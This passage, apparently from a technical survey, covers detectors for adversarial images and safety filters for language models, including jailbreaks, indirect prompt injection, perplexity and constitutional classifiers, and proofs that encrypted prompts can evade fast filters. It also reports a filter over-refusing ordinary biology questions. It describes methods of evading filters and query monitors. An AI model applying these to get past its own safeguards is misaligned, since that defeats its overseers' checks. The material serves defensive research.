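Echauz and colleagues had already concluded that no training could protect a model against all future attacks without making it less accurate in normal use. Bunzel's averages are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, and neither does a worked example with a single score.

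A detector's false alarms are best judged against the mistakes that adversarial training adds on ordinary images. Designers often accept false alarms on 5% of ordinary images. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 typically turns 7 or 8 of every 100 answers on ordinary images from right to wrong, and a wrong answer is usually worse than a rejection. A detector that stopped as many attacks could therefore do less harm on ordinary images, but most detectors have stopped far fewer when the attacker knew about them.

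### Other ways to train on errors

A designer can train the classifier to give every adversarial image one extra label, "adversarial", instead of its correct label. This puts the detector inside the classifier, but it discards information, because the designer knows the correct label for each image and never teaches it to the classifier. The results have been poor. The classifier of this kind that Carlini and Wagner tested was one of the easiest detectors for an informed attacker to evade.

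Kato and colleagues train a classifier together with a second function that decides when to reject. As in Chow's rule, a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c, but training minimises the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget. Rejecting a slightly altered image still incurs a loss of c, so training favours classifying such images correctly where possible. Robust accuracy with detection does not penalise these rejections.

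For linear models, Kato and colleagues can calculate the worst attack exactly, and they prove a limit on how much worse the system can do on new data than on its training data. The limit loosens with a larger budget and tightens with more data. They have no such guarantee for neural networks, for which nobody can calculate the worst attack efficiently.

Designers can also look for errors that have nothing to do with an attacker. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) searches for inputs on which several networks that do the same task disagree. The search starts from an ordinary input and follows gradients to push one network's answer away from the others' and to activate units that earlier inputs left inactive. It allows realistic changes such as different lighting. In one case, a self-driving system steered correctly on a photograph of a road but steered into the guardrail on a slightly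 darker version.

Pei and colleagues then added 100 of these inputs to the 60,000 MNIST training digits and trained three small networks for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial inputs. They gave each new input the label that most of the networks chose, so they needed no human labels.

This supports the training argument, at least for small networks on an easy dataset. It also meets Globus-Harris and colleagues' condition, since disagreement identifies the inputs and the majority vote gives a better answer for them. But the information comes from the other networks, so the method detects no error when all of them make the same mistake. This is a serious weakness against adversarial examples, which often transfer from one network to another.

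The same search can find faults in the training data. Pei and colleagues trained one network on normal MNIST digits and another on a copy in which 30% of the 9s were mislabelled as 1. They generated inputs that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the most similar images in the training set. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. The error signal was more useful here before deployment than it would have been at run time, because it led to wrong labels that someone could correct.

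### A verifier trained on hard examples

A designer can also train on errors but keep the result as a run-time check. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, who also designed GraphRectify, did this in *Learning to Verify*, released in November 2026. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. The verifier learns from altered images designed to be hard for both networks. For an image x with true label y and a chosen wrong label t, the search looks for an altered image x′ within 8 levels that minimises

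L(f(x′), t) − L(g(x′), y) + 0.05 · G(x′, t)

where f is the classifier, g is the verifier and L is the loss for the given label. The first term makes the classifier answer t, and the second makes the verifier lose sight of y. The third, G, makes the image's activations inside the classifier resemble those of real images of class t. To calculate it, Vashagh and Razavi-Far pick up to 256 activations per class that best separate real images of the class from adversarial images aimed at it, and record their typical values. They call this record the class's signature.

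The verifier is trained to give these images their true label while still matching the classifier on ordinary ones. The system does not use the signatures at run time. It rejects an input if the verifier gives the classifier's answer too low a probability. Each class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of ordinary images fall below it.

Under informed attacks within 8 levels, 57% of the successful adversarial images got past the verifier on CIFAR-10, 57% on SVHN, and 51% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. This is clearly better than the four simpler detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked, which included one based on the classifier's confidence and one on Mahalanobis distance. Between 98% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 attacks got past each of those. Three versions of the attack on the verifier gave almost the same result, which is mildly reassuring, although all three rely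 on the same kind of gradient steps.

The improvement comes from adversarial training. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out the hard examples in one CIFAR-10 run, the share of attacks that got through rose from 54% to nearly 100%. When they left out only the signatures, the share fell from 57% to 51%. The signatures helped the verifier label ordinary images correctly, but made it slightly worse at catching attacks.

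The protection did not extend to attacks limited by L2 distance. With a limit of 3.0, about 96% of the CIFAR-10 images and 95% of the SVHN images got through, compared with 38% of the STL-10 images. Image size probably explains much of this difference. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of only 1.74, so the attack could make much larger changes than any used to train the verifier. The same change to a full-size STL-10 image gives a distance of about 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is comparatively small.

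The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier, with the usual loss of accuracy. It classifies 85.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the original classifier. Using it only as a check preserves the original classifier's answers but rejects 5.6% of ordinary images.

This arrangement also limits what the verifier can stop. The two accuracies differ by 7.7 points, so the networks must disagree on at least 7.7% of ordinary images. The system rejects only 5.6%, so it accepts some images for which the verifier ranks another label higher. To get past the verifier, an attacker therefore needs it to rate the wrong label as likely enough, but not necessarily as the most likely.

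A rough calculation suggests that the verifier would have stopped more attacks if it had been used as the classifier. Out of 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the system classifies about 88 correctly and catches the attack on about 43% of those, so its robust accuracy with detection is roughly 38%. The true figure is probably lower, because the attacker tried only one wrong label per image. A small adversarially trained network on RobustBench reaches 52% at the same attack budget without rejecting any images, though it classifies only 86% of unaltered images correctly and may have had more training data. A direct test would attack the verifier alone, as an ordinary classifier, and compare its robust accuracy with that of the combined system.

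## Filtering the inputs of language models

A language model writes a reply to a piece of text called a prompt. Developers train most public models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also add a filter, which is a detector that reads the prompt, the reply or both and can stop the exchange. Detectors for vision-language models, such as SAEgis, still look for a tampered image, but a text filter usually has no tampering to look for.

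With images, the perturbation budget keeps changes small enough that testers can reuse the clean image's label. Attackers of language models can write any prompt and don't have to start from a clean one. Even a small edit to text can change its meaning, such as deleting "not" from an instruction. Robust accuracy therefore has no direct counterpart for language model filters, so testers count how many attempts from a collection get through, or measure how long skilled people take to find a way past the filter.

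A language model can also answer the same prompt well in many ways, so there is no single correct output to compare its reply with. An attack can succeed without causing a factual error, because an accurate answer to someone who asks for help with a weapon does more harm than a mistaken one.

The filter has to judge what a request is for, which is often unclear from the text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discusses this problem in a 2026 draft framework for rating attacks on its safeguards. A professional who tests a client's network does many of the same things as a criminal who breaks into it. The difference is who is doing it and whether they have permission. A user can claim to have permission, but a filter that sees only the prompt can't check the claim.

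### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an unusual prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a jailbreak universal if it reliably produces detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in one field, such as chemical weapons. They worry most about universal jailbreaks because a non-expert would need help with many steps and couldn't tell whether the answers were right.

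A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in text so that a model will follow it. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. The user is usually the victim of this attack, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak.

A planted instruction can look harmless. "Forward this message to the accounts department" is a normal request from the user but a suspicious one in a stranger's email. A filter for prompt injections must therefore take into account where each piece of text came from.

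### Perplexity filters

The simplest text filters measure how improbable a prompt is. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. For n tokens t₁ to tₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8, about the same as for a choice among three equally likely tokens. If the probabilities are 0.001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.0001, the perplexity is about 3,200. The filter rejects a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

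Perplexity filters, which flag text that is improbable under a language model, suited a type of attack that became prominent in 2023. The attack used an automatic search to find a string of tokens, usually gibberish, to add to a request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain et al., 2023) tested two versions of the filter. One scored the whole prompt, and the other scored it in short windows so that ordinary text couldn't hide a strange passage.

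Suppose a prompt has 60 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 3,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is 20^0.75 × 3,000^0.25, or about 70. A filter with a threshold of 100 would accept it, but one that scored the last 20 tokens separately would reject it.

An attacker who took the filter into account could almost always get past the whole-prompt version, but only 20% of such attacks got past the windowed one. The filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, averaged over several language models. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) cites similar work by Alon and Kamfonas, who found that using perplexity alone could cause many false alarms.

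*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar result for prompt injections. A perplexity filter scored the emails that Google's Gemini models retrieved. It worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings and badly against one that produced readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also raise false alarms, because their perplexity is naturally high. A perplexity filter detects a side effect of some attacks, like the detector that relied on the blank border of MNIST digits.

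*Against The Achilles' Heel* also describes a method by Kumar and colleagues that works with any safety filter. The method removes tokens from the prompt one by one, up to a limit d, and runs the filter on each shortened version. It accepts the prompt only if every version passes. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a request that the filter would otherwise reject, removing tokens from the end will eventually restore the original request, which the filter will reject.

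This guarantee covers only requests that the filter already flags as harmful. The method also runs the filter up to d + 1 times, and each run can raise a false alarm. With d = 20 and a false alarm rate of 1% per run, the method could reject up to 21% of ordinary prompts.

### Classifiers that read the prompt and the reply

A filter that judges meaning has to understand language, so developers now train language models as filters. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Microsoft and Nvidia also offer filters. A classifier that reads the model's reply can judge what the model wrote, without having to predict it from the prompt alone.

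Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used both kinds. They started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which kinds of content to allow and which to block. For example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote prompts and replies for each category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks and added ordinary harmless text. To cover a new danger, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

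The classifier for replies gives a new score after every token. It predicts from the text so far whether the complete reply will be harmful, and stops the reply if the score exceeds a threshold. Chatbots usually show a reply while the model is still writing it, and they can't take back what the user has already read.

In an automated test on jailbreaks held back from training, a Claude model refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed by 23.7%.

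The 95% is a detection rate for a fixed collection of attempts. Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier version, with rewards of up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak. But that version refused many more ordinary requests than the later one. The study therefore didn't show that one system could both withstand determined attackers and rarely refuse ordinary requests.

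*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced separate prompt and reply classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt because the meaning of a reply can depend on the question. The paper found that this made the filter more robust but increased its compute use by 50%.

A two-stage design reduced the compute needed. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, since an alarm only leads to a second check. If running the large classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, running the small one, which is about a third of the size, takes about 0.33. Sending 10% of traffic to the large one adds 0.10, for a total of about 0.43, most of it from the first stage.

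The newest version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations of the model it protects. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, which lowers the total computation from 0.43 to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction. For those exchanges, the final score combines the scores of the probe and the large classifier with nearly equal weights.

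The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless sentences before one becomes dangerous, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving most of the weight in the loss to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't stop a reply.

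The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| Filter | Computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
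| Small classifier, then large | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and easy to verify. If the first design still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as it did in 2025, the last would add less than 1%.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because it comes from very few failures. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the first design and one in 198,000 on the last. If the last design were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The reward scheme and the questions also changed between some of the tests.

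Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but when they rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the new architecture, such as better training data or a different threshold.

In informed testing in 2025 and 2026, experts with enough time and the right tools could still get past strong filters, though the best filters made this much harder.

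### False refusals when the filter is broad

The 0.05% figure is for a filter that covers a narrow set of weapons topics, measured on all the traffic of one Claude model in December 2025. Most of those requests had nothing to do with weapons, so the average is weak evidence of how the filter handles requests from a chemist or a biologist.

Anthropic relied on a filter when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It considered the model capable enough to help someone develop a biological weapon, so it blocked almost all biology questions at launch. When the filter flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. According to early Anthropic data cited by Tech Jacks Solutions, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

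The rate was far higher for scientific questions. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, without interference from the safeguards and 56% with it. These are exam questions, so most of the drop presumably came from false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" brought a response from the weaker model, though the same question soon worked normally.

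Some of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters with a "safety margin", blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Passing a blocked request to a weaker model reduces the harm of a false alarm, because the user still gets an answer.

Moving a classifier's threshold only trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). By August, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model as a result. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests but gave no detection rate. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model,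 so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

### Why a weaker filter must miss some prompts

A filter has to use much less compute than the model it protects, or it would double the compute needed for every reply. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no sufficiently fast filter can catch every harmful prompt, however the filter is trained.

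The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to write but slow to solve. The best-known one, from 1996, asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone can find the answer by starting with r and squaring it t times, taking the remainder each time. As far as anyone knows, there is no faster way without the primes, even with many computers, because each squaring needs the result of the last one.

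The person who wrote the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Suppose n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver has to square ten times. The writer knows that the remainders of powers of 2 after division by 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, and so can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4. The answer is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits and t can be in the billions.

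In the proof, the solution to such a puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request. The puzzle is set so that the model has time to solve it but the filter does not. The filter cannot distinguish the encrypted request from random bits. Ordinary text also contains randomness, because a sentence can be worded in many ways, so the proof uses the encrypted bits to choose the wording of a prompt that reads as innocent. The model can recover the bits from the prompt, solve the puzzle and carry out the request.

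A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the filter cannot distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones and flags both at practically the same rate whatever the threshold. Its ROC curve for these prompts is therefore close to the diagonal line of random guessing.

The theorem leaves a good deal open:

- It shows that such models exist, and the model in the proof was built to decode these prompts. It doesn't show that any model in use would do so, or that attackers would find this easier than other methods.
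- It covers filters that are much faster than the model. A filter with as much computing power could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues extend the result to stronger filters only if the attacker can use a key that belongs to the model.
- It covers filters that stand outside the model. A probe reads the model's activations, which might change once the model has decoded the request.
- It depends on unproven assumptions about which calculations are slow. A large quantum computer could solve the 1996 puzzle quickly, though newer puzzles are designed to resist one.

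A filter on the reply might still catch what a filter on the prompt missed. Ball and colleagues' second theorem is about replies, but it applies to a narrower case. They assume that the harm in a reply is locked inside a puzzle that would take exponentially longer to solve than the reply took to write, and that only the outside world reveals it. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a reply containing dangerous instructions that a person could read and follow.

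Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from external filters alone and that a model needs judgment of its own. The theorem supports the first claim, since it shows that some prompts can defeat every fast external filter. It doesn't show that a model's own judgment would be reliable, and filters could still stop nearly all the attacks people actually try.

### Detecting a bad answer or replacing it

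*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two kinds of defence. The defender trains and publishes a model f, and an attacker who has studied f sends an input x. With detection, the defender either flags x or lets the answer f(x) stand. With mitigation, the defender may also work out a new answer. A defence succeeds if the defender flags x or the final answer is right, but the defender must rarely flag ordinary inputs.

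The attacker may send any input, so there is no perturbation budget. Everyone has limited computing power and a limited number of examples to learn from.

For classification, a defender who can do either detection or mitigation can do both. To turn detection into mitigation, the defender returns f(x) along with the flag. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender computes the mitigated answer and flags x if it differs from f(x). This catches every error where f is wrong and the mitigated answer is right. On ordinary inputs both answers are usually right, so they agree. If f is wrong on 3% of ordinary inputs and the mitigated answer is wrong on 2%, they disagree on at most 5%.

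This resembles Tramèr's reduction between detectors and robust classifiers, but it needs no exhaustive search, so a real defender could run it.

The argument fails when a question has more than one right answer. If two models disagree about whether 91 is prime, one of them must be wrong. But if the question is to name a prime above 100, one model can answer 101 and the other 103, and both are right. A rule that flagged every disagreement would flag almost every ordinary request for a poem, a summary or a plan.

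With primes, the defender could check each answer. Gluch and Goldwasser consider tasks where the defender cannot do this and has only seen examples of good answers. They construct a generative task, one with many right answers, for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. The result assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including a form of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. If training uses K examples, mitigation needs only about √K new ones, while detection fails even with far more than K.

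An October 2026 revision, with Struss as a third author, adds a version about computing time. Each question has a level, the number of steps someone has already done in a long calculation whose steps can't be skipped. A right answer to a question at level ℓ must extend the calculation to at least level ℓ + √ℓ, and that answer can serve as the next question.

The attacker starts with an easy question, sends the model's answer back as a new question, and repeats this until the model fails. Any model fixed in advance must fail eventually, because its training covered only a limited number of steps. The attacker then encrypts the question the model failed on and sends it again, which hides the step it came from. Half of ordinary questions are also encrypted, so a defender can't reject all encrypted questions without rejecting half of normal traffic.

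A defender who can compute after seeing the question has a much easier task. If training covered a million steps, the attacker's question might be at about level 1,000,000. The defender can continue from there and reach a right answer in only about 1,000 more steps, without decrypting the question. For this task, this modest amount of computation defends better than any published model with a fixed flagging rule.

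The defender could run the same computation inside the flagging rule and compare the result with the published model's answer. In classification, this would turn the defence into an ordinary detector, so no such gap could arise. With language models, the two answers can differ even when both are right, so comparing them doesn't show whether the input is adversarial.

The task is artificial, and Gluch and Goldwasser don't claim that everyday language tasks share its structure. Their defence also performs a separate calculation instead of giving the published model more time to reason.

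Experiments on extra computation have had mixed results. The revision cites two studies. Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that language models usually resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer, but not when the attacker could shorten or divert the reasoning. Croce and colleagues tested defences that do extra work on each input in 2022. Under informed attacks, none of these defences did better than a fixed model, and all needed more computation.

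## Deciding where a detector is worth running

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary inputs. If it checks a million inputs and one in 10,000 is an attack, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 9,999 ordinary inputs. Only 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms are real. If a person spends a minute on each alarm, the review takes about 168 hours.

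If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

In the table, D is fixed at 95% and F at 1%. The last column shows how many times more a missed attack must cost than a review for the detector to be worth running, assuming that a review always stops the attack.

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught per million inputs | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Break-even cost of a missed attack |
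|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% | 106 reviews |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 12 reviews |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 2 reviews |
| 1 in 5 | 190,000 | 8,000 | 96% | 1 review |

If a review costs $2 and one input in 10,000 is an attack, the detector is worth running when a missed attack costs more than about $212. A fraudulent bank transfer could easily cost that much, but a wrong tag in a photo album would not.

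When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms matters much more than catching the last few attacks. In the first row, raising the detection rate to 100% would make 0.99% of alarms real, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make 8.7% real. An attacker who knows the detector can make these figures much worse. If the detection rate fell to 10%, a missed attack would have to cost about 1,000 times as much as a review for the detector to be worth running.

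### Validators for ordinary failures

When a validator looks for a classifier's ordinary mistakes instead of attacks, a much higher share of its alarms are real, because mistakes are far more common. Its test results are also more likely to hold in use, as long as the inputs stay similar to those in the test, because nobody is choosing inputs to get past it.

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several validators from software engineering. One of them, SelfChecker, is based on the observation that a network sometimes reaches the right answer in a middle layer but outputs a wrong one. At each layer, it uses kernel density estimation to find the class whose training images best match the input. It raises an alarm if most of a chosen set of layers match the input to a class other than the network's answer.

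In its designers' tests on images, SelfChecker flagged 60.56% of wrong answers and 2.04% of right ones. If a network is wrong on 5% of its inputs, about 61% of the alarms would be correct. Rejecting the flagged inputs would discard about 5% of inputs and reduce the error rate on the rest from 5% to about 2%.

The other tools measure different things:

- Dissector trains extra sub-models to separate unexpected inputs from normal ones. Building them takes a lot of manual work, and the tool is mainly for images.
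- DeepInfer starts from a condition on the network's output and works backwards through the layers to conditions on the input. It then compares how often a new input violates these conditions with thresholds from validation data. Its designers tested it on tables of data.
- Prophecy learns rules about which units are active when the network is right and when it is wrong. The rules at each layer give a verdict, and the majority decides.

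Pinconschi and colleagues had trouble reproducing the results of SelfChecker and DeepInfer on the original data, and even more trouble running them on other data. The two tools also used the same names for measures they calculated differently. After the researchers adapted the code, DeepInfer generally did best on tables and images, and SelfChecker used the most computing resources.

Validators can also reject usable inputs. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compares automated validators, which check whether an image resembles the training set, with human judges, who check, for example, whether it still shows a digit. Faint noise on the blank background of an MNIST digit doesn't affect people's judgement, but it can change a validator's decision, just as it triggered one of the early attack detectors.

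Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, used a linear classifier to detect four kinds of failure: ordinary mistakes, corrupted images, unfamiliar classes and adversarial images. The classifier's inputs are the activations of the last hidden layer together with the softmax probabilities, sorted by size. The table gives false alarm rates on ImageNet at a detection rate of 95%. The first four rows are for detectors each trained on one kind of failure, and the last is for a single detector trained on all of them.

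| Failure | Highest softmax probability | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 51% | 40% |
| Corrupted images | 33% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar scenes | 64% | 2% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 22% | 24% |
| All kinds together | 47% | 28% |

Ordinary mistakes remain hard to detect. The network in this test labels about 76% of ImageNet images correctly. Catching 95% of its mistakes would mean rejecting 53% of all images. Only about 2.5% of its answers on the remaining images would be wrong, but few operators could accept losing half their inputs.

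The detector's performance also depends on which kinds of failure its training data includes. On CIFAR-10, leaving out corrupted images lowered the area under the ROC curve on those images from 0.998 to 0.952, and leaving out one-step attacks lowered the area on those attacks from 0.999 to 0.822. Gorbett and Blanchard expect that an attack aimed at the last hidden layer would defeat the detector.

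A more recent validator describes a network's activations in terms of human concepts. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, learned a map from an image classifier's activations to the embeddings of the vision-language model CLIP. For each pair among 18 concepts, such as wheels and ears, the validator records which one the mapped activations are closer to. An image labelled "truck", for example, should be closer to wheels than to ears. The validator flags an image if its overall pattern is more like the stored patterns from wrong answers with the same label than those from right answers.

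The classifier was 96.7% accurate on ten classes. The validator caught 74% of images from a one-step attack, with false alarms on 6% of clean images, and 68% of images from projected gradient descent, with false alarms on 21%. Over all classes, it caught only 16% of the classifier's ordinary mistakes, with false alarms on 5% of correctly classified images. Because the classifier got only 3.3% of images wrong, about nine in ten of these alarms would be false. The paper's introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80% for both attacks and ordinary mistakes. The rates for single classes range from 50% to 100%, and the overall rate could not be as low as 16% if it counted the same images, so either the two were calculated differently or one is wrong.

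CLIP itself would have made a better check. It was 98.8% accurate on the same 5,000 test images and correctly labelled 145 of the 163 that the classifier got wrong. Flagging every disagreement between the two would therefore have caught at least those 145 mistakes (89%), with false alarms on about 0.9% of the classifier's correct answers. Hu and colleagues considered CLIP too computationally demanding to run on every input, but an operator with enough compute to do so might do better to use CLIP as the classifier.

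### Detectors that watch the history of queries

An attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers has to adjust an image step by step. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that one adversarial example takes between a thousand and a million queries, most of them small variations on the same image. A detector that stores earlier queries can look for these near-copies.

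Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, borrowed the idea from digital watermarking, where attackers probe watermark detectors similarly. They used it to hinder attempts to copy decision-tree models. Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner applied it to adversarial images in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their detector measured the distance from each query to the nearest earlier queries, but an attacker with many accounts could continue the attack after being caught.

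Blacklight compares queries from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values, divides the image into small windows and applies a one-way hash to each window, which produces a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into pixels. It uses a selection of these codes as the image's fingerprint and raises an alarm if a new query shares enough codes with an earlier one.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks. It detected most of them within two to six queries, and a slower-starting one within 40 on average. When the system rejected every query that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept trying. To save storage, the operator clears the query history every day or two. An attacker who sent only one query between resets to avoid detection would need almost three years to complete a 1,000-query attack, even with daily resets.

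The Blacklight paper also considers attackers who know about the defence. It argues that one-way hashes would prevent an attacker from optimising an image to change its fingerprint. It then simulates very efficient attackers who learn the exact gradient from each query. Blacklight detected every such attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's method and 81% of those modelled on projected gradient descent.

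Researchers later found ways around it. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues presented OARS, a method that probes the detector to find how much random noise makes two queries look unrelated, then adds that much noise during an ordinary attack. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), Lee, Fang and Chang used a simpler method, changing one random pixel in each window enough to alter its rounded value. This changes nearly every code, so the attacker doesn't need to reverse the hash.

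The defender could respond by treating less similar queries as a match, but that would flag more ordinary traffic. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors. The trade-off matters for security cameras, which naturally produce long runs of similar images. In Lee, Fang and Chang's tests, Blacklight at its recommended settings flagged 96 of 100 camera sequences on a system set up for ImageNet, and all 100 on one set up for CIFAR-10.

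Their method, released in June 2026, adds a second test. It first groups similar queries, using random rounding that the attacker can't predict. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the method takes the probability the classifier gave, for each query, to the label of the group's first image. A statistical test then checks whether each probability is related to the ones before it. In an attack they should be related, because each query builds on earlier answers.

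On sequences of 50 queries, the method detected all 100 attacks on each dataset and flagged none of the camera sequences. When Lee, Fang and Chang mixed ImageNet attacks into ordinary traffic, about 6% of the flagged queries were ordinary, compared with 42% for Blacklight. Both shares would be higher if attacks were rarer. The second test may also do worse on other kinds of video. For example, the classifier's probability for a road sign should rise steadily as a car approaches it, which could look like an attack.

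Lee, Fang and Chang tested only half of the new method, its grouping step, against informed attackers. Two attacks using OARS succeeded on 35% and 55% of ImageNet images against Blacklight, but neither produced an adversarial example against the grouping step on 20 images per dataset within 50,000 queries. They did not test an attack designed to hide the pattern in the probabilities, which an attacker might try to do by sending queries out of order or mixing in decoys.

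None of these detectors can stop an attack prepared elsewhere. If an attacker develops an adversarial image on a substitute model, the real system receives only the finished image and has no near-copies of it in its history. The same is true if the attacker has a copy of the real model, such as one from a product sold to the public. Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore proposed combining their detector with a separate defence against transferred attacks. Li and colleagues likewise left transferred attacks to adversarial training, arguing that they succeed less often than attacks that query the real model.

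### Repairing a classifier during a campaign

During a campaign, attacks may become common enough that most alarms are real, and the operator can then do more than reject inputs. Echauz and colleagues argued against overruling a well-trained classifier in normal use, but they proposed correcting its answers during a campaign and restoring the original classifier afterwards.

The classifiers in this study sort inputs into two classes, such as clean and malicious files, by comparing a score with a threshold. The ROC curve here describes the classifier itself, plotting the share of malicious files caught against the share of clean files wrongly flagged. If an attack campaign makes half of the answers in each class wrong at the usual threshold, that point on the curve falls to the line of random guessing. The rest of the curve may fall less, because a campaign doesn't affect all scores equally.

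Moving the threshold can't fully repair this, because the scores no longer have their old meaning. Suppose malicious files normally outnumber clean ones at a score of 1. During a campaign, attackers may send so many altered clean files with that score that clean files become the majority. Echauz and colleagues therefore re-estimate how the scores are distributed within each class and recalculate

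P(malicious | s) = p(s | malicious)·P(malicious) / [p(s | malicious)·P(malicious) + p(s | clean)·P(clean)]

for every score s. Where this probability has moved to the other side of one half, the system reverses the classifier's answer. In their one-dimensional example, a campaign that makes half of the answers wrong reduces accuracy from 93% to 50%, and reversing the answers near the threshold raises it to about 84%.

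Echauz and colleagues tried this on the MNIST classifier that separates 1s from other digits. They combined 2,400 ordinary digits with adversarial ones made by Carlini and Wagner's attack and simulated a campaign in which half of the inputs were misclassified. The re-estimated probability crossed one half at three scores, whereas a normal classifier's crosses at only one. Using it instead of the original score restored much of the ROC curve, but they published only the curves, without reporting the area under them or the accuracy.

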